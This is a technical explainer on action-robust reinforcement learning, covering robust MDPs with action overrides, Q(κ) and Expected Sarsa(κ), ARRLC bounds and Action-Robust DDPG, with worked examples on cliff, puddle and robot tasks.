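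This is the right answer to the problem as stated, but few designers would want it. It arises because a fall incurs a fixed penalty and ends the episode. If the agent returned to the start after a fall, as on the usual cliff board, it would be penalized for every fall until it reached the goal. The preference would then switch to the detour at about κ = 0.0099 and never switch back. Similarly, a grid controller whose episodes end at a blackout could prefer an early blackout to a long period of costly operation. The penalty for the blackout therefore needs to account for everything that follows it.

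### The worst case over a set of models

In the robust MDP that overrides define, each override policy σ produces one possible environment:

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − κ) P(s′ | s, a) + κ Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

R_σ(s, a) = (1 − κ) R(s, a) + κ Σ_b σ(b | s) R(s, b)

By choosing σ, the attacker therefore chooses the agent's environment. Tessler and colleagues show that the agent's best response to the attacker is its best policy against the worst environment.

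The equivalence holds only if the same σ appears in both formulas. Tessler and colleagues write the transitions and the rewards as two separate sets, which could be read as letting the adversary choose from each independently. Suppose one command gives an immediate reward of −5 and does no lasting harm, while another gives an immediate reward of 0 but leads to a state worth −20. Without discounting, a real attacker, who has to choose one command, can do at most 20 of damage. An adversary who could combine the immediate reward of the first with the consequences of the second would do 25.

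Robust MDPs can be hard to solve if the adversary's choices in different states constrain one another. If the choices are independent, the set of possible choices is *s-rectangular*, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that value iteration then finds an optimal robust policy efficiently. An adversary that can pick any action in any state satisfies this condition. One that can override the agent only once a day doesn't, unless the state records whether it has already done so that day.

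In some robust MDPs, the adversary has more information. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) considers *(s, a)-rectangular* models, in which the environment sees both the state and the agent's action before it chooses the transition. With overrides, seeing the action doesn't help the attacker, because the most harmful command is the same whatever the agent chose.

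Memory and randomness don't help the attacker either. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) fixes the agent's policy and treats the adversary's problem as another MDP, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and an "action" is a choice of transition probabilities. Under s-rectangularity, this MDP has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. An attacker who overrides actions can therefore do the most damage possible with one fixed command per state.

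The set of environments also includes milder ones. If σ equals the agent's own policy, overrides have no effect. Overriding with a probability below κ is equivalent to overriding with probability κ but sometimes keeping the agent's own action. The calculated return is therefore a lower bound for every override probability up to κ.

Liu and colleagues relate the set of policies an attacker can produce to *total variation distance*, a common limit in robust learning. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any group of actions. An attacker who replaces actions with probability κ moves a policy by at most κ. If the policy is deterministic, such an attacker can also produce any policy within distance κ of it.

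Policies that tie in the worst case may differ a great deal in milder environments. At κ ≈ 0.0105, both routes in the example are worth −6.06. If overrides on the ledge only wasted a step, the short route would be worth −3.03 and the detour still −6.06. *Best-Effort Policies* proposes breaking such ties by also requiring the policy to do as well as possible when the environment is not fully adversarial, which favours the short route here.

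### Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration

Value iteration updates both sides a little at each sweep. *Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration*, which Tessler and colleagues introduced, instead alternates between them:

1. Start with any override policy σ.
2. Keep σ fixed and calculate the agent's best policy against it. With σ fixed, P_σ and R_σ define an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver will do.
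3. Calculate the Q-values when the agent follows this policy and σ overrides it with probability κ. In every state, change σ to the action with the lowest Q-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the two-route example, suppose κ = 0.1 and the attacker can either waste a step or, on the ledge, push the agent off. If the designer starts with an attacker that always wastes a step, the short route is worth −3/0.9 = −3.33 and the detour −6.67, so the agent takes the short route. The algorithm then updates the attacker, which now pushes on the ledge because a push loses the agent 100 points and a wasted step at most a few. In the next round, the short route is worth −29.54, so the agent switches to the detour. The attacker's best commands stay the same, so the algorithm stops.

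Tessler and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Step 3 is simpler than in most two-player problems, where improving the adversary means solving a small max-min problem in every state. Here it only requires taking a minimum in each state, because the agent's best choice doesn't depend on the adversary's.

The intermediate values approach the answer from above, as when −3.33 fell to −6.67. A designer who stops early therefore has an estimate that is too optimistic, because the attacker in the calculation has not yet found the most damaging commands. Tessler and colleagues note that the roles can be swapped, so that in each round the algorithm calculates the attacker's full best reply and improves the agent by one greedy step. Each intermediate value is then the true worst-case value of the agent's current policy, which makes this version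 safer to stop early in a critical domain.

A *soft* version moves σ only a fraction η of the way towards its new choice in each round. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.99, compared with 0.9 for the full update. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to be less affected by inaccurate calculations, but they leave the analysis of errors to future work. They also warn that a small change in the attacker's policy can drastically change the agent's best reply. In the example, this happens near the point where the two routes tie.

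Both versions must solve a complete MDP in every round. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes them unsuitable when the rewards or transition probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn from samples.

### When control stays lost

If an attacker tends to keep control, each state needs two values, one for when the agent is in control and one for when the attacker is. Let κ now be the probability that the agent loses control after a step it controlled, and let μ be the probability that it regains control after a step it didn't. Then

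V_in(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [(1 − κ) V_in(s′) + κ V_out(s′)] }

V_out(s) = min_a { R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [μ V_in(s′) + (1 − μ) V_out(s′)] }

These equations are a two-controller case of the control transition function that Klima and colleagues defined in October 2018. If μ = 1 − κ, the two expressions in square brackets are equal, and the equations reduce to the earlier ones for independent overrides.

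The contraction argument still works, because the equations contain only maxima, minima and averages, multiplied by γ. A deterministic best response also exists, since only one side acts at a time. But the agent's own Q-values no longer show what the attacker will do. Disabling a protective relay may do little harm if the controller is likely to act at the next step, but great harm if the attacker is likely to remain in control. The calculation therefore needs separate Q-values for the steps the attacker controls.

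Suppose that each loss of control lasts five steps on average, so μ = 0.2. On the detour, the agent loses control before each move with probability κ. When it does, it wastes five steps on average before it regains control and makes the move. Each move therefore costs 1 + 5κ on average, and the six-move detour costs 6(1 + 5κ). The short route costs the same as before, because the first overridden step ends the run. The preference now switches at about κ = 0.0115 instead of 0.0105.

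Persistence makes the detour less attractive here, because a longer loss of control wastes more steps on the detour and can't make a fall any worse. On the cliff board, persistence makes the detour more attractive to an agent one row back from the edge, because a fall from there takes two consecutive overrides.

The designer also has to be careful about what κ measures. Suppose the agent loses control before 0.3% of its moves, for five steps each time. In the long run, about 1.5% of all steps are overridden. A designer who knew only this percentage and used it as κ in the model with independent overrides would choose the detour, at an actual cost of 6.09, compared with 3.88 for the short route.

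## Learning the best response from experience in small problems

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can calculate the best response, but most controllers have to learn the effects of their commands by trying them. Klima and colleagues adapted two standard learning algorithms to let an agent learn the same kind of values from experience. Both algorithms keep a separate table entry for every state and action, which limits them to small problems.

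### Q(κ) step by step

The agent starts with any table of Q-values and an assumed override probability κ. It then repeats four steps:

1. In state s, choose an action, usually by the ε-greedy rule.
2. Observe the action a that took effect, the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Look up the highest and lowest Q-values in s′, and calculate V(s′) = (1 − κ) max_b Q(s′, b) + κ min_b Q(s′, b).
4. Update the entry Q(s, a) with the usual temporal-difference rule, using r + γ V(s′) as the target.

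Only the third step differs from Q-learning, which uses the highest Q-value alone. Suppose the old entry is −5, the reward is −1, and the Q-values in the next state range from −100 to −3. With κ = 0.1, γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two algorithms update the entry as follows:

| | Q-learning | Q(κ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the next state | −3 | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−100) = −12.7 |
| Target | −4 | −13.7 |
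| Target minus old entry | 1 | −8.7 |
| New entry | −4.90 | −5.87 |

The same experience makes the action look better to Q-learning and worse to Q(κ), even though no override has occurred.

The table contains that −100 only because the agent once executed the action, perhaps while exploring. If all entries start at zero and the agent has never stepped off the cliff, the entry for stepping off is still zero, so the minimum doesn't reflect the danger. On the cliff board, every reward is negative, so untried actions look best and the agent soon tries them. But a grid controller can't learn this way when trying a command would cause a blackout.

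### Expected Sarsa(κ)

The other algorithm, *Expected Sarsa(κ)*, replaces the maximum with an average over the agent's own policy, including its exploratory moves:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) Σ_b π(b | s′) Q(s′, b) + κ min_b Q(s′, b)

Suppose the next state has four actions, worth −3, −5, −5 and −100, and ε is 0.1. The average under the agent's policy is about −5.5. This makes the state worth about −15.0, so the entry falls from −5 to −6.10.

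Expected Sarsa(κ) includes the disastrous action both as the attacker's choice, with probability 0.1, and as the agent's own exploratory action, with probability 0.9 × 0.025. This is correct if the agent keeps exploring after training. If it stops exploring when training ends, the values are too pessimistic, and Q(κ) is the better choice. The two algorithms' targets become the same as ε approaches zero.

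### Other ways to value the next state

Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, a close predecessor of Q(κ), also mixes the maximum and the minimum, but with a weight β in place of κ. García and Fernández (2015), in a survey of safe reinforcement learning, place Gaskett's work among methods that take the worst outcome into account. Klima and colleagues claim that their more general κ-operator, which can average over any list of controllers, is new. Their weight κ is also the probability of an event, so a designer can compare it with a record of faults and intrusions. Gaskett's β is a degree of pessimism, and it is harder to say what evidence would justify a particular value.

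*Minimax-Q* is older and addresses a harder problem. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered two players with opposite goals who act at the same time, so that the outcome depends on both actions. The table has an entry for every combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o, and the value of a state is

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

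The maximum is over probability distributions, because a predictable player may lose. At every update, the algorithm must find the best distribution by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

Littman tested this on a simplified soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid. After training several policies, he held each one fixed and trained a challenger to beat it. The ordinary Q-learning policies, which are deterministic, won no games against their challengers. The Minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%, depending on their training opponent. A fully trained Minimax-Q policy should break even against any challenger, so Littman concluded that a million training steps had not been enough.

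An agent facing overrides doesn't need Minimax-Q, because only one side's action takes effect at each step. With four commands, Minimax-Q would store 16 entries per state, but each would be a weighted sum of two ordinary Q-values. Q(κ) stores four entries per state and needs only their maximum and minimum. Minimax-Q also requires observing the attacker's actions, whereas Q(κ) computes the attacker's choice from the agent's own table.

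A more recent method also changes only the value of the next state. *Clipped Q-Learning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, caps this value at a chosen threshold and shows that the agent then behaves as if preparing for a worst-case change in the environment. In the worked example, a cap of −10 would replace −3 with −10, regardless of the values of the other actions in that state. Q(κ) targets the danger of overrides more precisely because it lowers the value of states where a harmful action is available, while the cap lowers the value of promising states in general.

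### Why the estimates converge

Each sweep of value iteration updates every entry using exact averages over the possible next states. A learning agent updates one entry at a time using a single sampled next state, so each target is right only on average. If the learning rate stays high, the entry keeps jumping towards the latest sample, but if the rate shrinks too fast, the entry stops moving before it reaches the right value.

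The standard conditions rule out both problems. Each entry's learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, because an entry's learning rates can't add up to infinity if the agent updates it only finitely many times.

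The other requirement is that the rule for valuing the next state is a *non-expansion*, meaning that it never widens the gap between two tables of Q-values. The rule in Q(κ) is a non-expansion for the same reason that value iteration converges. So is the rule in Expected Sarsa(κ), which is also a weighted average. When κ and ε are both 0.1, it gives a weight of 0.81 to the maximum of the four Q-values, 0.09 to their plain average, and 0.10 to their minimum. With discounting, errors then shrink on average with each update, and the falling learning rate averages out the noise.

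Klima and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for a fixed κ, both algorithms converge with probability 1 to the robust Q-values. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1. They use the same symbol for both limits, but the limits differ because Expected Sarsa(κ) with a fixed ε converges to values that account for the reward lost by exploring forever. Klima and colleagues also observe that an earlier proof, for agents that never stop exploring, can be read as covering random faults with a fixed κ.

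They conjecture that Expected Sarsa(κ) might converge if ε gradually falls to zero, but they don't prove it. Their argument for a vanishing κ seems to extend to this case. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the table's entries stay bounded, so the effect of exploration on each target goes to zero with ε.

That argument belongs to their other convergence result, in which κ itself tends to zero during training. The target in Q(κ) differs from the one in Q-learning by at most

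γκ × (the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values in any state)

If the gap is 100 and κ is 0.01, the difference is at most 1, and it goes to zero as κ does. The agent therefore ends up with the ordinary optimal Q-values, as does Expected Sarsa(κ) if its exploration also goes to zero. A designer could shrink κ during training to make an agent cautious early on, but the final policy would have no protection against overrides, so the result for a fixed κ is the relevant one for a critical domain.

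### What changes without discounting

Like the proof for value iteration, these convergence proofs don't cover the undiscounted cliff and puddle experiments. Littman warns that some undiscounted games have no optimal strategy, because it is always better to put off a risky move a little longer.

Two extra conditions prevent this. The agent must have some policy that eventually reaches the end of the episode whatever the attacker does, and any behaviour that never reaches the end must incur an unlimited penalty. The cliff board meets both for any κ below 1. The goal is never more than 14 moves away, so an agent heading straight for it has at least a (1 − κ)¹⁴ chance of reaching it without an override. With κ = 0.1, this is about 23%, and since the agent can always try again, it eventually succeeds. The agent loses a point per step, so if it never arrives, its return is minus infinity.

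Under these conditions, the robust values exist and repeated sweeps converge to them. A proof for learning from samples would also have to show that the estimates stay bounded, which discounting ensures. It is simpler to stop every episode after a fixed number of steps and include the number of remaining steps in the state, which removes the need for discounting.

The experiments also depart from the theory by using a constant learning rate. This does little harm to Q(κ) and Expected Sarsa(κ) in a deterministic environment, because executing the same action in the same state always produces the same reward and next state, so there is no noise to average out. Ordinary Sarsa still has noise because it samples the next action. This fits the cliff board results of Klima and colleagues, where every algorithm except Sarsa reached the same result at different learning rates.

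Sarsa did even worse when two agents had to cooperate. In the October 2018 experiments by Klima and colleagues, its errors did not settle within 300,000 episodes. When the agents couldn't communicate, Sarsa often failed to reach the goal, so the researchers also plotted its best runs separately, about a quarter of the total. Even these runs did much worse than the κ methods. Beating Sarsa on these boards is therefore weak evidence for a new algorithm, and Expected Sarsa is a harder baseline to beat.

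### Two agents and one robot

In the puddle experiments, two agents steer the robot and share a table of Q-values for joint actions. The attacker takes over each agent with probability κ/2, and never both at once.

The value of a state now depends on what the partner does while the attacker controls the other agent. Suppose each agent can choose X or Y, and the joint Q-values are:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
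| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent's action is X | 0 | −10 |
| First agent's action is Y | −10 | −1 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose X, which is worth 0. In both 2018 papers, Klima and colleagues have the partner follow this plan. If the attacker controls the first agent, that agent executes Y while the partner still chooses X, and the result is −10.

The 2019 formula is different. In place of the fixed partner, it has

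min_{a₁} max_{a₂} Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Under the usual reading, the attacker picks a₁ first and the partner replies with the best a₂. If the attacker picks X, the partner chooses X and gets 0. If the attacker picks Y, the partner chooses Y and gets −1. The attacker therefore picks Y. With κ = 0.1, the state is worth −1.0 under the 2018 formula and −0.1 under the 2019 one.

The formula in the 2019 paper doesn't match its footnote. According to the footnote, the order of the minimum and maximum reflects an all-knowing attacker who moves last, but that attacker would require the opposite order, max_{a₂} min_{a₁}, which gives −10 here. The same formula and footnote appear in the slides by Bloembergen and colleagues, which reproduce an earlier draft, so the mismatch didn't arise in final editing.

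The 2019 formula would suit a partner that notices a takeover and reacts within the same step. Two grid controllers that send their commands simultaneously can't do this, so the formula is too optimistic for them.

The 2018 formula has problems of its own, because it fixes the joint action before considering overrides. Suppose the vertical agent can stay level or move down, while the horizontal agent can move one or two cells to the right. Below the nearer cell is a puddle. The joint Q-values are:

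| | One cell right | Two cells right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay level | −5 | −6 |
| Move down | −100 | −7 |

The joint action with the highest Q-value is to stay level and move one cell. With κ = 0.1, its expected value is

0.9 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × (−6) = −9.8

The middle term is for a takeover of the vertical agent, and the last is for a takeover of the horizontal agent. Moving two cells instead gives

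0.9 × (−6) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.05 × (−6) = −6.05

The horizontal agent can protect the robot against a takeover of the vertical agent in the same step. A single agent can't do this because an override replaces its whole action. With two agents, choosing the joint action with the highest Q-value is no longer always the best response.

The 2018 formula also fails to be a non-expansion. If two joint actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the partner's planned action, and the value of the state can jump. The 2019 convergence proof therefore covers the 2019 formula but wouldn't cover the earlier one. Choosing the joint action after averaging over the possible takeovers solves both problems:

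V(s) = max_{a₁, a₂} [ (1 − κ) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_{b₁} Q(s, b₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_{b₂} Q(s, a₁, b₂) ]

In this formula, the attacker moves last. The convergence argument applies because the formula contains only maxima, minima and weighted averages. The agents must then also choose their actions using the expression in brackets instead of the highest joint Q-value.

Klima and colleagues also tested agents that can't communicate. Each keeps its own table of Q-values and predicts that its partner will take whichever action it has taken most often so far. Since neither agent knows the other's Q-values, each plans only for a takeover of itself, with probability κ/2.

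### Experiments with the right κ

In the first set of experiments, κ matched the true probability of an attack. The routes that Q(κ) learned on the two puddle boards from 2018 show how its caution grows:

| κ | Path length on the 10 × 10 board | Path length on the 6 × 6 board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.001 | not shown | 6 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 16 | not shown |

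On both boards, the robot lost 1,000 points for stepping into a puddle and 1 point for an ordinary move. If an attacker who controls one particular agent can push the robot into a puddle, a step in that position loses about 5 points on average at κ = 0.01, so a detour of a few moves is worthwhile. On the smaller board, at κ = 0.001 and 0.01, Q(κ) found a safer route that was as short as the one from Q-learning but further from the puddles. Q-learning values these two routes equally.

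On the larger board, Klima and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50,000 episodes and then tested it for another 50,000 with attacks, averaging over 100 runs. Q(κ) earned the highest return. When the probability of an attack was only 0.001, it stepped into puddles more often than some of the other algorithms but still earned more in total because it avoided long detours. This is what a best response should do, although an operator who cares only about avoiding accidents would have to set a larger penalty for them.

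The 2019 paper reduced the puddle penalty to 100 and added the cliff board. Its first experiment compared a deterministic board, a board where 10% of the executed actions were random, and one where an attacker picked 10% of them. Klima and colleagues measured early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes, repeated 300 times. For converged performance, they averaged over 100,000 episodes, repeated 10 times.

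The κ methods did better than the other algorithms in the early episodes, most clearly when there were attacks. This fits how the updates work. After a single fall, Q-learning lowers the entry for stepping off the edge, but the maximum in that cell stays the same, so nothing changes in the neighbouring cells. In Q(κ), the next time the agent arrives from a neighbouring cell, the minimum passes a share of the penalty back to that cell, and the agent soon starts to avoid the edge.

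After long training, the κ methods still beat Q-learning and Sarsa, but Expected Sarsa sometimes matched them. With ε = 0.1, its value estimates already account for occasional random steps off the cliff, so it learns much of the caution required.

In the second experiment, the agents trained for 100,000 episodes on a deterministic board without attacks. The researchers then tested them with attack probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2. On the cliff board, Expected Sarsa and Sarsa matched the κ methods over parts of this range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe routes that lose little reward.

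A rough calculation supports this explanation. The route along the edge has about ten places where the agent could fall, losing a little over 100 points each time, while taking the second row adds two steps. Leaving the edge is therefore worthwhile once κ exceeds about 0.002. From the second row, the attacker needs two consecutive overrides to push the agent off, so moving up to the top row is worthwhile only when κ exceeds about 0.04. There are only three sensible routes, and a moderately cautious algorithm picks the right one over much of the tested range without knowing κ.

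The puddle board offers more routes, with different lengths and risks. The κ methods clearly outperformed the others there, and Q(κ) did best at every attack probability. On the smaller board from October 2018, Q(κ) beat Q-learning whether or not the agents communicated, and Expected Sarsa(κ) did at least as well as Expected Sarsa.

In the tests that followed attack-free training, only the κ methods were given any information about the attacks, and they were given the exact probability. These tests show that Q(κ) uses that information well, but not that it beats an ordinary algorithm trained against simulated attacks. The comparison in which attacks occurred during training comes closer to testing this, and the advantage over Expected Sarsa was clearest at the start.

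### Bounding how much experience the agent needs

The convergence proofs show that Q(κ) eventually finds the right values, but not how quickly. In the first workshop paper, Q-learning and Q(κ) improved more slowly than the on-policy algorithms when given between 1,000 and 10,000 training episodes. This is partly because an agent using ε-greedy exploration keeps trying actions it already understands well.

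Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates* (ARRLC). The agent keeps two estimates for each action, one optimistic and one pessimistic. With high probability, the optimistic estimate is at least as high as the best achievable robust value, and the pessimistic one is no higher than the value of the agent's current policy. The gap between them then limits how much the policy could still improve.

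Episodes last H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. At each step, the agent plans to take the action with the highest optimistic estimate. A simulated attacker plans to take the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate.
2. With probability κ the attacker's action takes effect, and otherwise the agent's does.
3. The agent records the reward and the next state, and updates its estimates of R and P.
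4. After the episode, the agent works backwards from the last step with the robust Bellman equation. It adds a bonus to each optimistic estimate and subtracts the same bonus from each pessimistic one. The bonus shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action.

Suppose the values in some state can lie between 0 and 100, κ is 0.1, and the estimates are as follows:

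| Command | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 60 | 70 |
| Charge | 40 | 80 |
| Connect | 5 | 50 |

The agent tries "charge", because it might be worth 80. The attacker tries "connect", because it might be worth only 5. The value of the state lies between

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77

If further trials narrow the range for "charge" to 50–55, the agent switches to "hold", and the value of the state then lies between 54.5 and 68. The agent and the simulated attacker both focus their exploration on actions that could still change the answer. The attacker deliberately searches for the worst command, which an ε-greedy agent would encounter only by chance. This is one reason Liu and colleagues train the agent in a simulator.

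The range for the starting state is the *certificate* in the algorithm's name. It bounds the return that the current policy would earn under attack, and its width bounds how far the policy could be from the best one. When training ends, the algorithm outputs the policy with the narrowest range. Q(κ) has no such range, so its user can't tell from the table alone whether training has run long enough.

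Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a small tolerance δ, ARRLC finds a policy within δ of the best robust return after a number of episodes of order

S A H³ / δ²

apart from logarithmic factors. They also bound the *regret*, which is the total shortfall from the best robust policy over all K training episodes. It grows at most like √(S A H³ K), so the average shortfall per episode falls with the square root of K.

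No algorithm can do better in general, up to logarithmic factors, because ordinary MDPs already have lower bounds of the same orders. Planning for overrides therefore doesn't make learning harder in this sense. But the argument relies on the case κ = 0, so it doesn't show how the difficulty changes as κ grows.

General algorithms for two-player games can also solve the problem, but they need more data. According to Liu and colleagues, the bound for one such method is larger by a factor of A, and for another by a factor of H². This is much like the extra data that Minimax-Q needs because its table is larger.

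The bound is too loose for planning a training run. The cliff board has 48 cells and 4 actions. With H = 100, rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 1 point on that scale, the formula gives 192 million episodes before constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues report about 5 seconds of computing time per 100 episodes on this board, so the run would take about 111 days. The bound is this large because it has to hold for the hardest problem of that size, and in practice the algorithm learns much faster.

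They also give a version that, like Q(κ), updates only the entries it visits and doesn't estimate P or R. Its bound is of order S A H⁵ / δ², which is 10,000 times larger than the bound for the version that estimates them when H is 100. To keep the policy stable, this version replaces it only when the new policy's guaranteed return is higher.

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC with κ = 0.2 on the cliff board and on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent balances by pushing a cart. After training, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or with a fixed harmful one (a step down on the board or a push to the left on the cart). Overall, ARRLC earned a much higher return than a similar algorithm that ignores overrides. It also converged faster than the κ method of Klima and colleagues.

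This second comparison doesn't show how much of ARRLC's advantage comes from its more directed exploration. ARRLC replans after each episode using everything it has learned, while the κ method changes one entry per step, so ARRLC would probably need fewer episodes even without that exploration. Testing the version that doesn't estimate P and R could have separated the two effects, but the published experiments don't include such a test.

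The guarantee also assumes that the agent trains in a faithful copy of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) criticises assumptions of this kind, since the physical world is far more complex than any agent that models it. One way to relax them is to allow extra regret proportional to both the number of episodes and the distance between the model and reality. But this usually requires the model to be about equally accurate in every state, and realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. A grid simulator, for example, may be accurate in normal operation but poor close to a blackout, which is where an attacker would try to push the network.

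## Learning it with neural networks and continuous actions

Q(κ) finds the attacker's action by looking through one row of a table. A controller that sets a battery's charging rate or the torques in a robot's joints can't do this, because its actions are real numbers. Rounding them to a few levels is practical only when each action consists of few numbers. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, has eight motors, so ten torque levels per motor would give 100 million actions in every state. The state also consists of 27 real numbers.

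Researchers therefore estimate Q-values with a *neural network*, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a state and an action and returns an estimate, and it generalises from actions the agent has tried to similar ones it hasn't. But it evaluates only one action at a time, so the agent would have to search for the lowest value over all actions at every update.

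### A second network to supply the bad action

The highest Q-value is just as hard to find. *Deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a widely used algorithm from 2015, avoids this search by training a network, the *actor*, to output the best action directly. The network that estimates Q-values is called the *critic*. Training adjusts the actor's weights in small steps that raise the critic's estimate for the actor's action.

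Tessler and colleagues add a third network, the *adversary*, and adjust its weights to lower the critic's estimate. If training succeeds, the actor outputs roughly the best action in each state and the adversary outputs roughly the worst, so the agent doesn't have to search for either.

Training can fail to find the worst action because it only follows the local slope. Suppose the best action in some state is worth −3, and the Q-value has two low points: −12 at a torque of −0.3 and −100 at a torque of 0.9. An adversary that starts near −0.2 may settle at −0.3 and never find the other. With κ = 0.1, the state then appears to be worth

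0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−12) = −3.9

while the exact rule gives −12.7. A table with accurate entries can't make this mistake. With an adversary network, the calculated return is a floor only if the adversary has actually found the worst action, and nothing in the algorithm checks this.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had already trained a policy and an adversary together in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, alternately training each for a while with the other fixed. Their adversary pushes on parts of a simulated robot's body, such as a foot, without overriding the robot's own actions. The robot's motors may be unable to produce the same forces, so the Q-values of its own actions can't be used to tell which push would do the most harm.

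Tessler and colleagues object that such methods need control over a simulator and lack theoretical guarantees. An adversary that only replaces motor commands needs no special access to the physics.

### Replacing an action or blending it

Tessler and colleagues write α for the adversary's strength in both of their models, but it measures two different things. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, it is the override probability κ. In the *noisy action-robust MDP*, it is the adversary's share of every executed action:

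executed action = (1 − α) a + α ā

Here a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. Suppose the agent chooses a torque of 0.8 and the adversary chooses −1. With α = 0.1, blending always produces a torque of 0.62. Replacement with κ = 0.1 produces 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 the rest of the time. The average torque is the same, but a robot that can tolerate 0.62 might fall over at −1.

If torques range from −1 to 1, blending with α = 0.1 can't change any action by more than 0.2. An agent can protect itself fully by staying far enough from danger to correct errors of that size. It can't protect itself fully this way against replacement, which can change an action by as much as 2, though only at some steps. Blending also requires actions with intermediate values, such as a battery's charging rate, so it can't be used for a choice like whether to connect a backup line.

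With blending, unlike replacement, the agent may need to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The reward is therefore highest at −1 and 1, and zero at 0.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent always chooses 1. The adversary replies with −1, the executed action is 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the expected reward is

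½ (0.9 + 0.1ā)² + ½ (−0.9 + 0.1ā)² = 0.81 + 0.01ā²

Any push that hurts one of the agent's actions helps the other, so the adversary can do no better than ā = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.81.

| Agent's policy | Blending, α = 0.1 | Replacement, κ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 or −1 with equal probability | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Choosing actions at random helps only if the adversary must act before seeing which action was chosen. So a grid operator facing an attacker who blends its own commands with the operator's would gain something by keeping each command unpredictable.

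Blending also makes policy iteration harder. Improving the adversary now requires solving a max-min problem in each state, and the convergence proof for the soft version no longer applies.

### Action-Robust DDPG

*Action-Robust DDPG* has a version for each model. The version for replaced actions repeats these steps:

1. Execute the actor's action with probability 1 − κ and the adversary's with probability κ, usually with some exploration noise added.
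2. Store the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a memory of past experience.
3. Draw a random batch from the memory. Update the actor, then move the critic's estimates towards the target r + γ [(1 − κ) Q(s′, μ(s′)) + κ Q(s′, μ̄(s′))], where μ is the actor and μ̄ is the adversary.
4. After N rounds of step 3, update the adversary once.

If the actor outputs the best action and the adversary the worst, the target in step 3 is the same as in Q(κ). The target uses slowly changing copies of the three networks, because training a critic towards its own latest estimates tends to be unstable.

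The update for the actor's weights θ follows the gradient

(1 − κ) × average over states of [ ∇_θ μ(s) × ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = μ(s) ]

The first factor shows how to change the weights to get more torque. The second is the slope of the Q-value, which shows whether a little more torque would help. The adversary's gradient has the same form, but with κ in place of 1 − κ and the slope taken at the adversary's own action. The adversary changes its weights to lower the Q-value.

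Suppose κ = 0.1 and the actor outputs a torque of 0.5, where the slope is 2. The adversary outputs −0.7, where the slope is 5. The actor then moves towards more torque with a strength of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the adversary moves towards less with a strength of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Neither gradient uses the other network's action. The networks affect each other only through the critic, which estimates future value under their mixture. As in the tabular case, the agent adapts by entering different states.

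In the version for blended actions, both gradients use the slope at the blended action, a torque of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 0.38 in this example. The actor and the adversary therefore push this torque in opposite directions.

Soft policy iteration solves the agent's problem completely before moving the adversary a small step. It is hard to tell when a neural network has finished learning, so Tessler and colleagues approximate this by updating the actor a fixed number of times, N, before each adversary update.

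### What the 2019 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tried adversary strengths of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. They also compared training without exploration noise, with noise added to the actions, and with noise added to the networks' weights. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and tested the final policy over 100 episodes, without an adversary but with body masses that had not occurred in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with weight noise, its best variant in their tests.

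Replacement performed best with an override probability between 0.1 and 0.15. With blending, small changes to the settings could change the results radically, with no clear pattern. The remaining tests used a strength of 0.1 in both versions, with ten actor updates per adversary update for replacement and one for blending.

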